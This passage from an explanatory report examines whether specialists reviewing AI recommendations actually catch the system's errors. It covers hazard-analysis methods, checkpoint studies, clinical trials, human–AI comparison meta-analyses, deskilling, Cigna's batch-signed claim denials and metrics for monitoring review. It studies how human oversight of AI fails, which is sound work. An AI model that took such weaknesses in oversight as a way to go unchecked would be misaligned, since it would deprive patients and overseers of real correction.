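| The pharmacist notices (one in three) | 18 | 36 |

If the pharmacist sees only the same allergy field as the physician, the pharmacist's check at the last branch catches no errors, and 54 patients get the wrong drug instead of 36. Drawing the tree forces the assessor to ask what each person looks at. However, the tree has to start from a failure that somebody has already thought of, and it suits chains of steps better than situations in which people and software keep responding to each other.

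### When every part works as designed

In the pipeline with the lost "no", only the first program made a mistake. The others handled their inputs correctly, and the physician may have reviewed the recommendation properly too. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding accidents that arise from the way the parts interact. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* sets out its four steps, which for the hospital's pipeline might go like this:

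1. **Define the losses to prevent.** Here it is harm to a patient from the wrong antibiotic.
2. **Draw who controls what, and what feedback they get.** The physician controls the prescription, and the screen is the main feedback.
3. **Find the unsafe actions.** The physician could approve a drug based on a false allergy, fail to prescribe at all, or prescribe too late.
4. **Find out why someone would take them.** The screen shows "Allergy: penicillin" in the same way whether a specialist confirmed it years ago or the software inferred it a minute ago.

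The fourth step leads to a remedy that "the transcript was wrong" doesn't suggest, which is to show where the allergy came from.

In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (2025), Foote, McClatchy and colleagues used the method at a US hospital whose new treatment system had to exchange data with software from other vendors. They identified 119 control actions and 496 ways these could be unsafe. Existing checks were unlikely to detect 239 of them, or weren't designed to. Most came from interactions between staff and software, not from software failures.

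A team of seven met monthly for about a year to do this work, and they produced no probabilities. Another team might have made a different list. The team's second most common remedy was oversight by a physicist or another colleague. The results of Court and colleagues are a good reason to test such oversight before relying on it.

The three methods work best together. A hospital can use STPA to find out how the parts could mislead one another, FMEA to examine each step in turn, and event trees to quantify the risk from the few errors that could cause serious harm.

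### Checkpoints along the way

Suppose the hospital adds a checkpoint after the third step, where a nurse reads the extracted facts back to the patient. If this corrects 65 per cent of the errors made up to that point, the share of flawed decisions falls from 7.6 to 4.3 per cent. If the hospital instead trained the final reviewer to catch every error from the last step, the share would fall only to 7.0 per cent.

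In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied errors in a pipeline of four language model steps that extracted figures from company reports, calculated changes, wrote a commentary and edited it. They altered 346 figures after the first step. GPT-4o, judging by plausibility alone, detected 72.0 per cent of the alterations in the output of the first step and 50.9 per cent in the final text. By then a wrong cost figure had often become a percentage, and then a sentence about rising costs. Detection may also have dropped partly because some of the altered figures no longer appeared in the text.

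In another experiment, a program compared the figures with the correct ones. When it did this after every step and passed corrections on, 16.2 per cent of the altered figures survived to the final report, compared with 58.4 per cent when it checked only at the end and 60.7 per cent without any check. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the final check, which could detect errors but not correct them. In the first experiment, a similar program still detected 67.1 per cent of the alterations in the final text, so a final check that could send the report back would have done much better. But the program had the right figures to compare with, which a hospital usually lacks. The more useful result is that the first checkpoint caught 75.4 per cent of the alterations and all three together caught 76.9 per cent. It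 helps to check a fact while it is still in a form that somebody can compare with its source.

Checkpoints also have drawbacks. In about a third of the cases where the program caught an alteration, the next step left a gap instead of using the correction, and the quality rating of the reports fell. People at a checkpoint can also miss errors. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, planted errors at three checkpoints of the Radiation Planning Assistant. At the first, four junior physicians caught 75 per cent of the wrong treatment requests. After they complained that the form was too condensed, the developers rearranged it, and five new participants caught every error.

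At the second checkpoint, one radiation therapist pointed out every faulty scan aloud, then got distracted and approved them all. At the third, physicists had to page through a long document of contours. After the researchers fixed a display fault and restarted the test, none of the physicists noticed that part of the target outline was missing. Because of this result, the researchers counted only the other two checkpoints as safeguards, instead of all three, and decided to have physicians check the contours before they approve the plan.

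### What the reviewer needs to see

The fifth premise holds only if the screen lets the physician trace the recommendation back to the facts behind it. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that AI summaries identify their source documents and dates, and separate documented facts from the software's interpretation. In the hospital's pipeline, the allergy could appear as "Penicillin, from today's conversation", with the sentence from the transcript and a button that plays the recording. The transcript's wording, "Reaction to penicillin that I know of", is odd, and a physician who notices this can check it against the recording in five seconds.

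The link has to lead to the original recording. Jiang and colleagues reduced unsafe outputs in heavy noise by making the software quote the transcript for each important claim and delete claims without a matching quotation. This removes claims that the language model made up, but it can't detect a "no" missing from the transcript, because the quotation still matches. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) suggests that the speech recogniser output a confidence score for each word, so that the screen can mark doubtful ones. That would help with misheard words, though perhaps less with dropped ones.

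*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found that missing information was the main problem with AI summaries of patient records, and notes that it is harder to detect than invented content. The software may have left out important notes because it could process only a limited amount of text at once. Summaries by people also have gaps and mistakes. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in those by other clinicians. But a physician who writes a summary has at least opened the record, while one who receives a summary may not know which documents it covers.

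The screen should list what the software didn't process, such as "two scanned letters not included". It should also distinguish "the patient said no" from "nobody asked". In one case in *NSIDDx*, the software treated seven symptoms as absent. It had only inferred that six of them were absent, and those inferences counted against the correct diagnosis. Rabotin and colleagues describe a clinician who asked about black stools and bright red blood through an interpreter, who translated only the part about blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient had neither.

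People may not use information even when it is displayed. Court and colleagues put "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the name of the target for half of the plans in their study. The physicists did no better on those plans, possibly because they didn't expect the name to include anything about margins.

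## Testing the specialist and the system together

According to the argument from review, a system is much less risky when a specialist checks its recommendations than when it acts alone. An assessor can test this directly by comparing three results on the same kind of case: the specialist alone, the system alone, and the specialist with the system's advice.

The argument depends on comparing the pair with the system alone, which shows what review adds. A comparison with the specialist alone shows what the system adds, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy it. Many trials, including the Swedish mammography trial MASAI, compare the pair only with unaided specialists, so an assessor can't infer from them how many of the system's errors the specialists stopped.

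### What each design can show

| Design | What happens | What it can measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The system answers cases with known answers | The system's error rate on those cases | The reviewer |
| Reader study | Specialists judge the same stored cases with and without advice | All three results, case by case | Real workload and consequences |
| Silent trial | The system runs on live cases and nobody sees its output | How often system and specialist err on real cases, and how often they err together | What specialists do with the advice |
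| Randomised trial on written cases | Chance decides which specialists get advice | The effect of advice on their answers | Gathering the facts, and what happens to patients |
| Cluster-randomised trial in practice | Chance decides which clinicians or clinics get the system | The effect on patients | Usually the system alone, and rare harms |

A benchmark takes the least effort of these tests, but it is also the least like a real decision. Bokov and colleagues compared second opinions by eight models on published hospital cases, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest on every component. No physician used those opinions to treat anyone, so the ranking can't show which model would lead to the fewest wrong treatments.

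Reader studies are more informative, but researchers usually choose a set of cases with far more errors than a clinic would see, as Taib and colleagues did in their mammography study.

A silent trial is a sensible step before a hospital shows anyone the recommendations. The hospital could run its antibiotic system silently for three months and compare the recommendations with what physicians prescribed and how the patients fared. It would learn how often the system errs on the hospital's own records, including those with scanned letters, and how often physicians err on the same patients. It wouldn't learn the catch rate, because no physician would see a recommendation. The consultations with hidden suggestions in the study by Cusacovich and colleagues worked like a small silent trial.

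Researchers often randomise clinicians instead of patients. A clinician who learns something from the system's advice on one patient may use it when treating the next patient without the system, so the same clinician's decisions with and without the system would make a poor comparison.

### Comparing all three

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest collection of three-way comparisons, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium. People and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

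This average covers two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination did better than both on average (*g* = 0.46), which supports the conclusion of the argument from review. Where the AI alone was better, the combination did worse on average than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), which contradicts that conclusion.

One experiment outside medicine shows both patterns. It used the same interface and pool of participants, and equally accurate AI, for different tasks. When people sorted fake hotel reviews from real ones, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which scored 73 per cent by itself. When they identified birds in photographs, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which again scored 73 per cent by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also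 good at judging when to trust the AI.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Only ten of the 74 papers in the analysis had a condition where participants learned the right answer after each case. Human–AI combinations tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants got this feedback (*g* = 0.12), and slightly worse when they didn't (*g* = −0.17). The estimates are uncertain, and no study varied the feedback experimentally. The explanation is still plausible, because people can hardly learn when to distrust a system if they never find out when it was wrong. But many reviewers work without such feedback. A loan officer, for example, rarely learns whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

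In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians who used it. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the physicians had an hour for up to six cases, while the researchers had refined the model's instructions in advance. The model's result came from only three runs through the six cases, and the confidence interval for its lead over physicians without AI was 2 to 30 percentage points. The same group's 2025 trial covered treatment decisions. As Bokov and colleagues summarise it, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outscore the model alone.

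In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better-designed exchange between physician and AI would help. They instructed GPT-4 to list where its assessment agreed and disagreed with the physician's and to comment on each diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's opinion before answering, and 43 gave their own answer before seeing it. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone.

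Whether the AI or the physician went first made no clear difference to the total score, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first. This counts against the advice that physicians should always commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation.

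The order also changed what the AI wrote, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answers. In a sample of 29 cases per group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when the physician answered first, and in 3 per cent when the AI answered first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the software generate it before receiving the physician's view.

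The gap between the system alone and physicians using it was widest in a study of lung cancer. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,250 treatment plans from 250 physicians and scored them against requirements that a panel of senior specialists had written for each case. Physicians scored 53 points out of 100 unaided, 61 with reference material from the system's knowledge base, and 66 with the system itself. The system alone scored 19 points higher than the physicians who used it.

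| Task | Specialist or person alone | System alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from written cases (2024, medians) | 74 | 92 | 76 |
| The same cases with a structured exchange (2026) | 75 | 87 | 85 (AI first), 82 (AI second) |
| Lung cancer treatment plans (2026) | 53 | about 85 | 66 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |

The medical scores measure something narrower than good treatment. In the diagnostic trials, the final diagnosis earned only two of 19 points, and most of the rest were for listing findings for and against each possibility. A physician who reached the right diagnosis but wrote little could score below a model that wrote everything down. The lung cancer score measures how much of what the panel wanted appears in the plan. None of these scores measures how many patients a wrong answer would have harmed.

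### Trials with patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide most of the care there. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant read what the officers entered in the patient's record and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

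The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients with the assistant and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, but the data are compatible with a range from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The assistant group probably had a higher raw failure rate but lower adjusted odds because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 of the assisted patients and 401 of the others.

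Expert reviewers rated the assisted officers' notes and treatment plans clearly better, but the improvement did not measurably benefit patients. This is a good reason not to rely on scores for written answers.

The experts also examined 1,000 of the assistant's red alerts. They judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered their choice justified in only 284. So in at least 439 cases, an officer disregarded some or all of the safe advice without good reason. Among these alerts, neglecting good advice was a much bigger problem than accepting bad advice.

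The MASAI trial provides better evidence on outcomes because it was much larger. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, whose researchers ran the trial, the AI sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those with a 10 went to two radiologists.

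In the completed trial, reported by Sánchez, cancers that came to light between screening rounds, many of which an earlier reading might have found, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

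Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test the AI alone. Going by the figures in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, for every 100 cancers that two radiologists found, one radiologist and the AI together found 104 and the AI alone found 98. The radiologist seems to have added about six cancers to what the AI found, although the confidence intervals overlap. This supports involving a specialist, but the AI replaced a second reader, so the result may not apply to a radiologist who only approves or rejects the AI's findings. A full comparison would also need the number of healthy women recalled under each arrangement.

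### Does review add errors or remove them?

People in medicine now openly disagree about what to do when an AI system alone outperforms the specialist who reviews it. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) states the worry in its title.

The case for narrowing review starts from arithmetic. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of right recommendations that reviewers turn into wrong decisions. Review lowers the number of wrong decisions only if

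*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The hospital's antibiotic system makes 100 errors in 10,000 recommendations, and physicians catch 90. Review therefore reduces the total number of errors as long as physicians replace fewer than 90 of the 9,900 correct recommendations, or 0.9 per cent, with wrong ones. If the vendor improves the system until it makes only ten errors, and physicians catch nine, the limit falls to nine in 9,990, or 0.09 per cent. Physicians who wrongly change one correct recommendation in 500 made the old system safer, but with the new one they cause about 20 errors and prevent nine. As a system improves, review of the same quality can therefore start to cause more errors than it prevents.

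The results on written cases and the neglected red alerts in Kenya fit this argument. Its supporters can also cite cases where less review has worked. MASAI removed the second radiologist from most readings. Sánchez reports a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which a system screened for eye disease with no specialist checking its results. The system correctly identified 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and 90.7 per cent of those without it, which met the targets agreed with the US regulator.

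Defenders of review answer that in a written case somebody has already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the tests and decided which findings to write down. Everett and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that models may have an advantage on written cases because their training data include many similar texts. In the simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, physicians had to find the facts by talking to a simulated patient, and the assistant alone was not clearly better than the physicians, whether or not they had its help. Even when assessed alone, the assistant worked from the answers to the physicians' questions. The Kenyan assistant likewise depended on what the clinical officers had entered.

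This is the defenders' best point, but it may not last. Medical Economics reports that language models have also outperformed physicians at gathering information, citing simulated examinations. Physicians' remaining advantage would then be access to what a simulation lacks, such as a physical examination or a relative in the corridor who mentions the penicillin reaction.

Accountability is another reason to have specialists review recommendations, and accuracy scores do not measure it. A patient or a refused borrower can ask a named person to explain the decision, and that person can lose a licence over it. A society may reasonably accept some extra errors to keep this. But accountability does not require a specialist to review every case. A hospital could hold a chief pharmacist responsible for the system's rules and results, as it already does for other equipment and procedures.

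Tests can miss rare failures. Goh and colleagues left exceedingly rare diseases out of their six cases, so their trial could not have shown whether a system fails badly on them. If a test finds no catastrophic errors in *n* independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A test of 1,000 cases with no catastrophic errors is therefore compatible with up to about 300 in 100,000 recommendations. Systems also sometimes do poorly outside the developer's tests. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that was already in clinical use when outside researchers evaluated it. They found that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

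Rare failures are a good reason to want a safeguard, but its defenders still have to show that reviewers stop those failures. The experiments with images of white blood cells suggest that people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare.

Evidence from pooling diagnoses by people and AI is more encouraging. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and models outperformed groups of only people or only models because people and models made different errors. Berger and colleagues note that such gains are well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically. This supports asking a specialist for a separate opinion, which is a different task from reviewing a recommendation.

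The three-way comparisons show that the argument's conclusion does not hold as a general rule. A specialist's review does not always make a system safer, and on some tasks it makes the average result worse. But the comparisons are too weak to justify removing physicians from decisions in which the system depends on them for its facts. It is better to narrow review one type of case at a time, and only after a trial has measured outcomes, as MASAI did. Routine readings that the system handles better can then be checked less, which leaves specialists more time for cases where they have information the system lacks.

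### A better average with new severe errors

Because severe errors count for more, a system can correct many ordinary mistakes and still do harm overall if it introduces a few dangerous ones that specialists would not have made by themselves. In this invented example, 10,000 patients are treated under each arrangement:

| | Specialist alone | Specialist with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 500 | 300 |
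| Severe errors | 10 | 15 |
| Decisions without error | 94.9% | 96.9% |
| Harm, if a severe error counts as 100 minor ones | 1,500 | 1,800 |

The pair makes 38 per cent fewer errors but causes 20 per cent more harm. The change in the number of severe errors is the number the system adds minus the number it prevents. The system might prevent seven of the specialist's ten severe errors and add 12 new ones. If it added only seven, both columns would show ten severe errors and the system would look harmless, although seven patients would have suffered a severe error because of it.

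An AI system can remove some of a clinician's errors and introduce others. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used such a system in 2024. In 118 consultations, the clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient that the final version removed completely. In 115 consultations, the system gave actively harmful advice, and clinicians kept 67 of these recommendations, more than half, in their final notes. By these counts, the system removed more risks than it added. But the counts don't measure how severe each risk was, so they can't establish whether the system did more good than harm.

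Everett and colleagues found a similar mixture. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 falls were by a single point.

New errors may also be concentrated in cases that look safe. In the simulated consultations, the physician's list included the right diagnosis in 62.3 per cent of cases without the assistant and 74.6 per cent with it. The share rose by 43.9 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases but fell by 7.7 in the easiest quarter. Part of this contrast is probably an artefact, because Cusacovich and colleagues classed a case as easy if the physicians without assistance had done well on it, and some cases counted as easy because those physicians had been lucky. Still, a hospital should check whether advice makes specialists worse at cases they used to get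 right, since routine cases make up most of their work.

Trials in practice are rarely large enough to settle the matter. A common approximation for the number of patients needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

where *p* is the average rate of the outcome and *d* the difference to detect. It gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. In the Kenyan trial, 0.3 per cent of assisted patients and 0.4 per cent of the others died or went to hospital. To confirm a difference of 0.1 percentage points, the formula calls for about 56,000 patients per group. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations that likewise put the total at more than 100,000, over ten times the number they enrolled. They caution that the absence of a difference in their data is not evidence that the two ways of working are equally safe.

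### What a trial has to report

Since a trial can seldom count enough severe harms, it has to make the individual errors visible. An assessor should look for the following in the published results:

1. Results for the specialist, the system and the pair on comparable cases. If treating patients on the system's advice alone would be unethical, a silent run can supply the system's figures.
2. The number of decisions that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong after the advice. This requires a record of the specialist's first answer, at least for a sample of cases.
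3. Separate results for right and wrong advice.
4. A severity grade for every error, from specialists who don't know which group it came from, and a short description of each severe one.
5. The highest rate of severe error that the data still allow, even when the trial found none.
6. Results by type of case and by the experience of the user.

Few studies provide all of this. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. It also found that factual errors remained common, at roughly 26 to 36 per cent, even where documentation had improved. It recommends that future trials put safety and error measures first.

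The report also has to name the exact version of the system. MASAI used version 1.7. When researchers ran that version and a newer one on the same Norwegian mammograms, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one. Under MASAI's rule, mammograms with the top score go to a second radiologist, so a software update would also change which mammograms get a second review.

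## Whether review stays effective in daily use

A trial measures how well specialists review a system over a few weeks or months, and the specialists often know researchers are counting their mistakes. The hospital then uses the system for years. The sixth premise of the argument from review is that the catch rate does not fall over that time.

There are good reasons to expect review to become less effective in daily use. If the antibiotic system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a physician who handles ten recommendations a day sees a wrong one about every two weeks, and a dangerous one much less often. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that vigilance declines when errors are rare. The paper quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that organisations install automation because it does the job better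 than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Managers may also fill the time the system saves with more cases, and staff may start using the system for kinds of cases that nobody tested it on.

### What a reviewer needs

To stop a wrong recommendation, a reviewer needs enough time to examine it, the information that would expose the error, the competence to recognise it, and the authority to refuse without penalty. The EU's AI Act and the EDPS cover these conditions differently:

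| Condition | AI Act (high-risk systems) | EDPS paper |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No specific requirement | Enough time for the kind of decision at issue |
| Information | Reviewers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Reviewers have what they need to evaluate the decision |
| Competence | The organisation assigns people with the necessary competence and training | Expertise in the field, and training that includes examples of the system's failures |
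| Authority | Reviewers can disregard, override or reverse the output | Reviewers do not fear consequences for overriding |

The duties on information and overriding come from Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system to choose competent, trained reviewers and give them authority and support. This division makes sense because a vendor can build an override button, but only the hospital can give physicians time to use it. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Article 14 also calls for reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak safeguard. Wrong advice misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial even though they had 20 hours of AI training.

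Reviewers may have the authority to override a system but little practical ability to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much support they got. Advisers at the employment offices could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

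The EDPS also says that reviewers must want to prevent harm to the people affected, a condition the table leaves out. It cites a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer with plenty of time and full authority may therefore still approve an unfair refusal because it suits the bank.

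### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Physicians at the American health insurer Cigna were qualified to review claims, but they seem to have had neither the time nor the information to do so. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a Cigna program that flags a claim for denial when the patient's diagnosis isn't on the company's list of acceptable diagnoses for that test or procedure. Laws and regulations in many US states require a physician to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to former employees, Cigna's physicians signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took only 10 seconds.

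Internal documents showed that Cigna's physicians issued more than 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. They had roughly four minutes to decide whether to approve expensive care in advance, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by the campaign group PNHP. At that pace, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours. Some medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job.

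Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it disputed that physicians could reject claims without examining them. It also stressed that these reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays and not whether a patient gets care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the list, defended the approach on grounds of cost. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, and in his view the program identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

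Reading each file carefully is useful because the list can be wrong. It was wrong about at least one patient, a physician whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna rejected the claim and then the appeal, and paid only after an outside reviewer found the test justified, seven months after the test was done. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so few such errors would come to light, and a small number of appeals is little evidence of how many denials are correct.

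No court has decided whether Cigna's physicians reviewed the claims properly. Six patients sued in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case, and InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three of the six lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment. The others' claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (an administrator's duty to act in members' interests) went forward. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions broke the law and that PXDX is an "algorithm". In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages (*Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation*, 2026). They were coordinating witness interviews with a similar class action in Connecticut.

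### Loss of skill

Cigna's physicians may have been able to judge the claims if they had opened the files. Review can also fail if specialists gradually lose the ability to do the task because the system does it for them.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Nineteen experienced physicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent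 of 648 patients after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A drop of that size would matter to patients, but the AI may not have caused it. No comparable centres went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. The workload did change, with the centres' total rising from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Even with AI, the physicians found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. This suggests that different patients or busier physicians may explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time for someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies to lose the skill. The physicians may instead have searched less carefully once they were used to having help, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

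The study did not measure what share of the AI's errors the physicians caught. But a lasting loss of skill would lower that share, because reviewers mostly catch errors in cases they would have got right alone. The physicians who used CORA, the dermatology assistant, caught 34 per cent of its errors, and had initially been right in 52 per cent of those cases. If a few years of use lowered the 52 per cent to 42 and nothing else changed, they would catch 27 per cent. A hospital's overall accuracy could still be higher than before it had the system, so it might not notice the loss of skill until the system failed or went offline.

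### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) quotes his argument that people are "unable to perform the desired oversight functions", so policies that rely on them "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms". A benefits office that could not otherwise defend an unreliable system can point to the official who checks the system's output. The office then has less reason to fix the system or to ask whether it should use one at all.

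According to the EDPS, IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. Its providers had assumed that oncologists would catch any errors, but many lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so.

Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the reviewer. If a physician approves a fatal dose that the system recommended, the physician has signed the prescription, even if the hospital allowed only 30 seconds for the decision. Researchers call this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The EDPS therefore recommends that investigators ask why the organisation let warnings pile up or gave unclear instructions before they ask why the reviewer missed the error.

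Defenders of review can reply that, besides accountability, it lets patients and borrowers contest decisions, which they can do only if somebody has the power to reconsider a decision and change it. A duty to review can also help people in court. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the claims against Cigna went forward because the company's own rules required a physician to evaluate the need for care. Without that requirement, the patients would have had a much weaker case.

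People should be able to contest a decision, but they can do that by appealing to someone with enough time and authority, without a specialist signing every routine decision. An outside reviewer, for example, overturned Cigna's denial after two Cigna physicians had signed the letters. A right to appeal doesn't help people who never use it, however. An assessor can value review for other reasons, but should not count it as lowering the error rate unless somebody has measured a reduction.

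Green proposes moving from human to institutional oversight. Before the public or its representatives approve the plan, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The EDPS describes a related proposal that would also rotate reviewers, so that they don't become too close to the provider, and publish the results of their performance tests. Both proposals are compatible with keeping a reviewer.

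### What to monitor

A hospital that wants to rely on the sixth premise needs to keep measuring after the system goes live. Each available measure has a weakness, so it needs several:

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Many decisions faster than anyone could read the file | A screen left open during a phone call looks like careful review |
| Overrides by type of case | Almost none for a type in which the system is known to err | A low rate may mean good advice or no review |
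| Planted errors | The catch rate falls below a limit set in advance | Reviewers may recognise the tests |
| Outcomes | More allergic reactions or returning infections | Severe harm is rare and may come to light late |
| Performance without the system | Specialists do worse on cases they used to get right | Different patients or a busier ward can have the same effect |
| Software version | Any change | Vendors may update a system without telling its users |

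The share of very fast decisions is more useful than the average time per case. If half of a ward's decisions take two seconds and the other half take four minutes, the average of about two minutes looks reasonable.

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect and the hardest to interpret. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed the recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The officers may have been deferring to the system, or it may have been right that often. A fall in the rate is ambiguous too. In this invented example, physicians override only wrong recommendations:

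| | System wrong | Share of errors caught | Override rate | Errors missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5% | 80% | 4% | 100 |
| Second year, if the system improved | 1.25% | 80% | 1% | 25 |
| Second year, if review got worse | 5% | 20% | 1% | 400 |

The hospital's override rate falls from 4 to 1 per cent in both versions of the second year, but physicians miss 16 times as many errors in one version as in the other.

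Overrides can also be mistakes. In a pilot in Utah, an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, and physicians have to authorise each renewal in the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the system recommended. When they asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases, so the second physician approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first had not. This could mean that the first physicians were too cautious, or that the second ones deferred to the system. A hospital could find out by giving the second physician the case without the system's recommendation.

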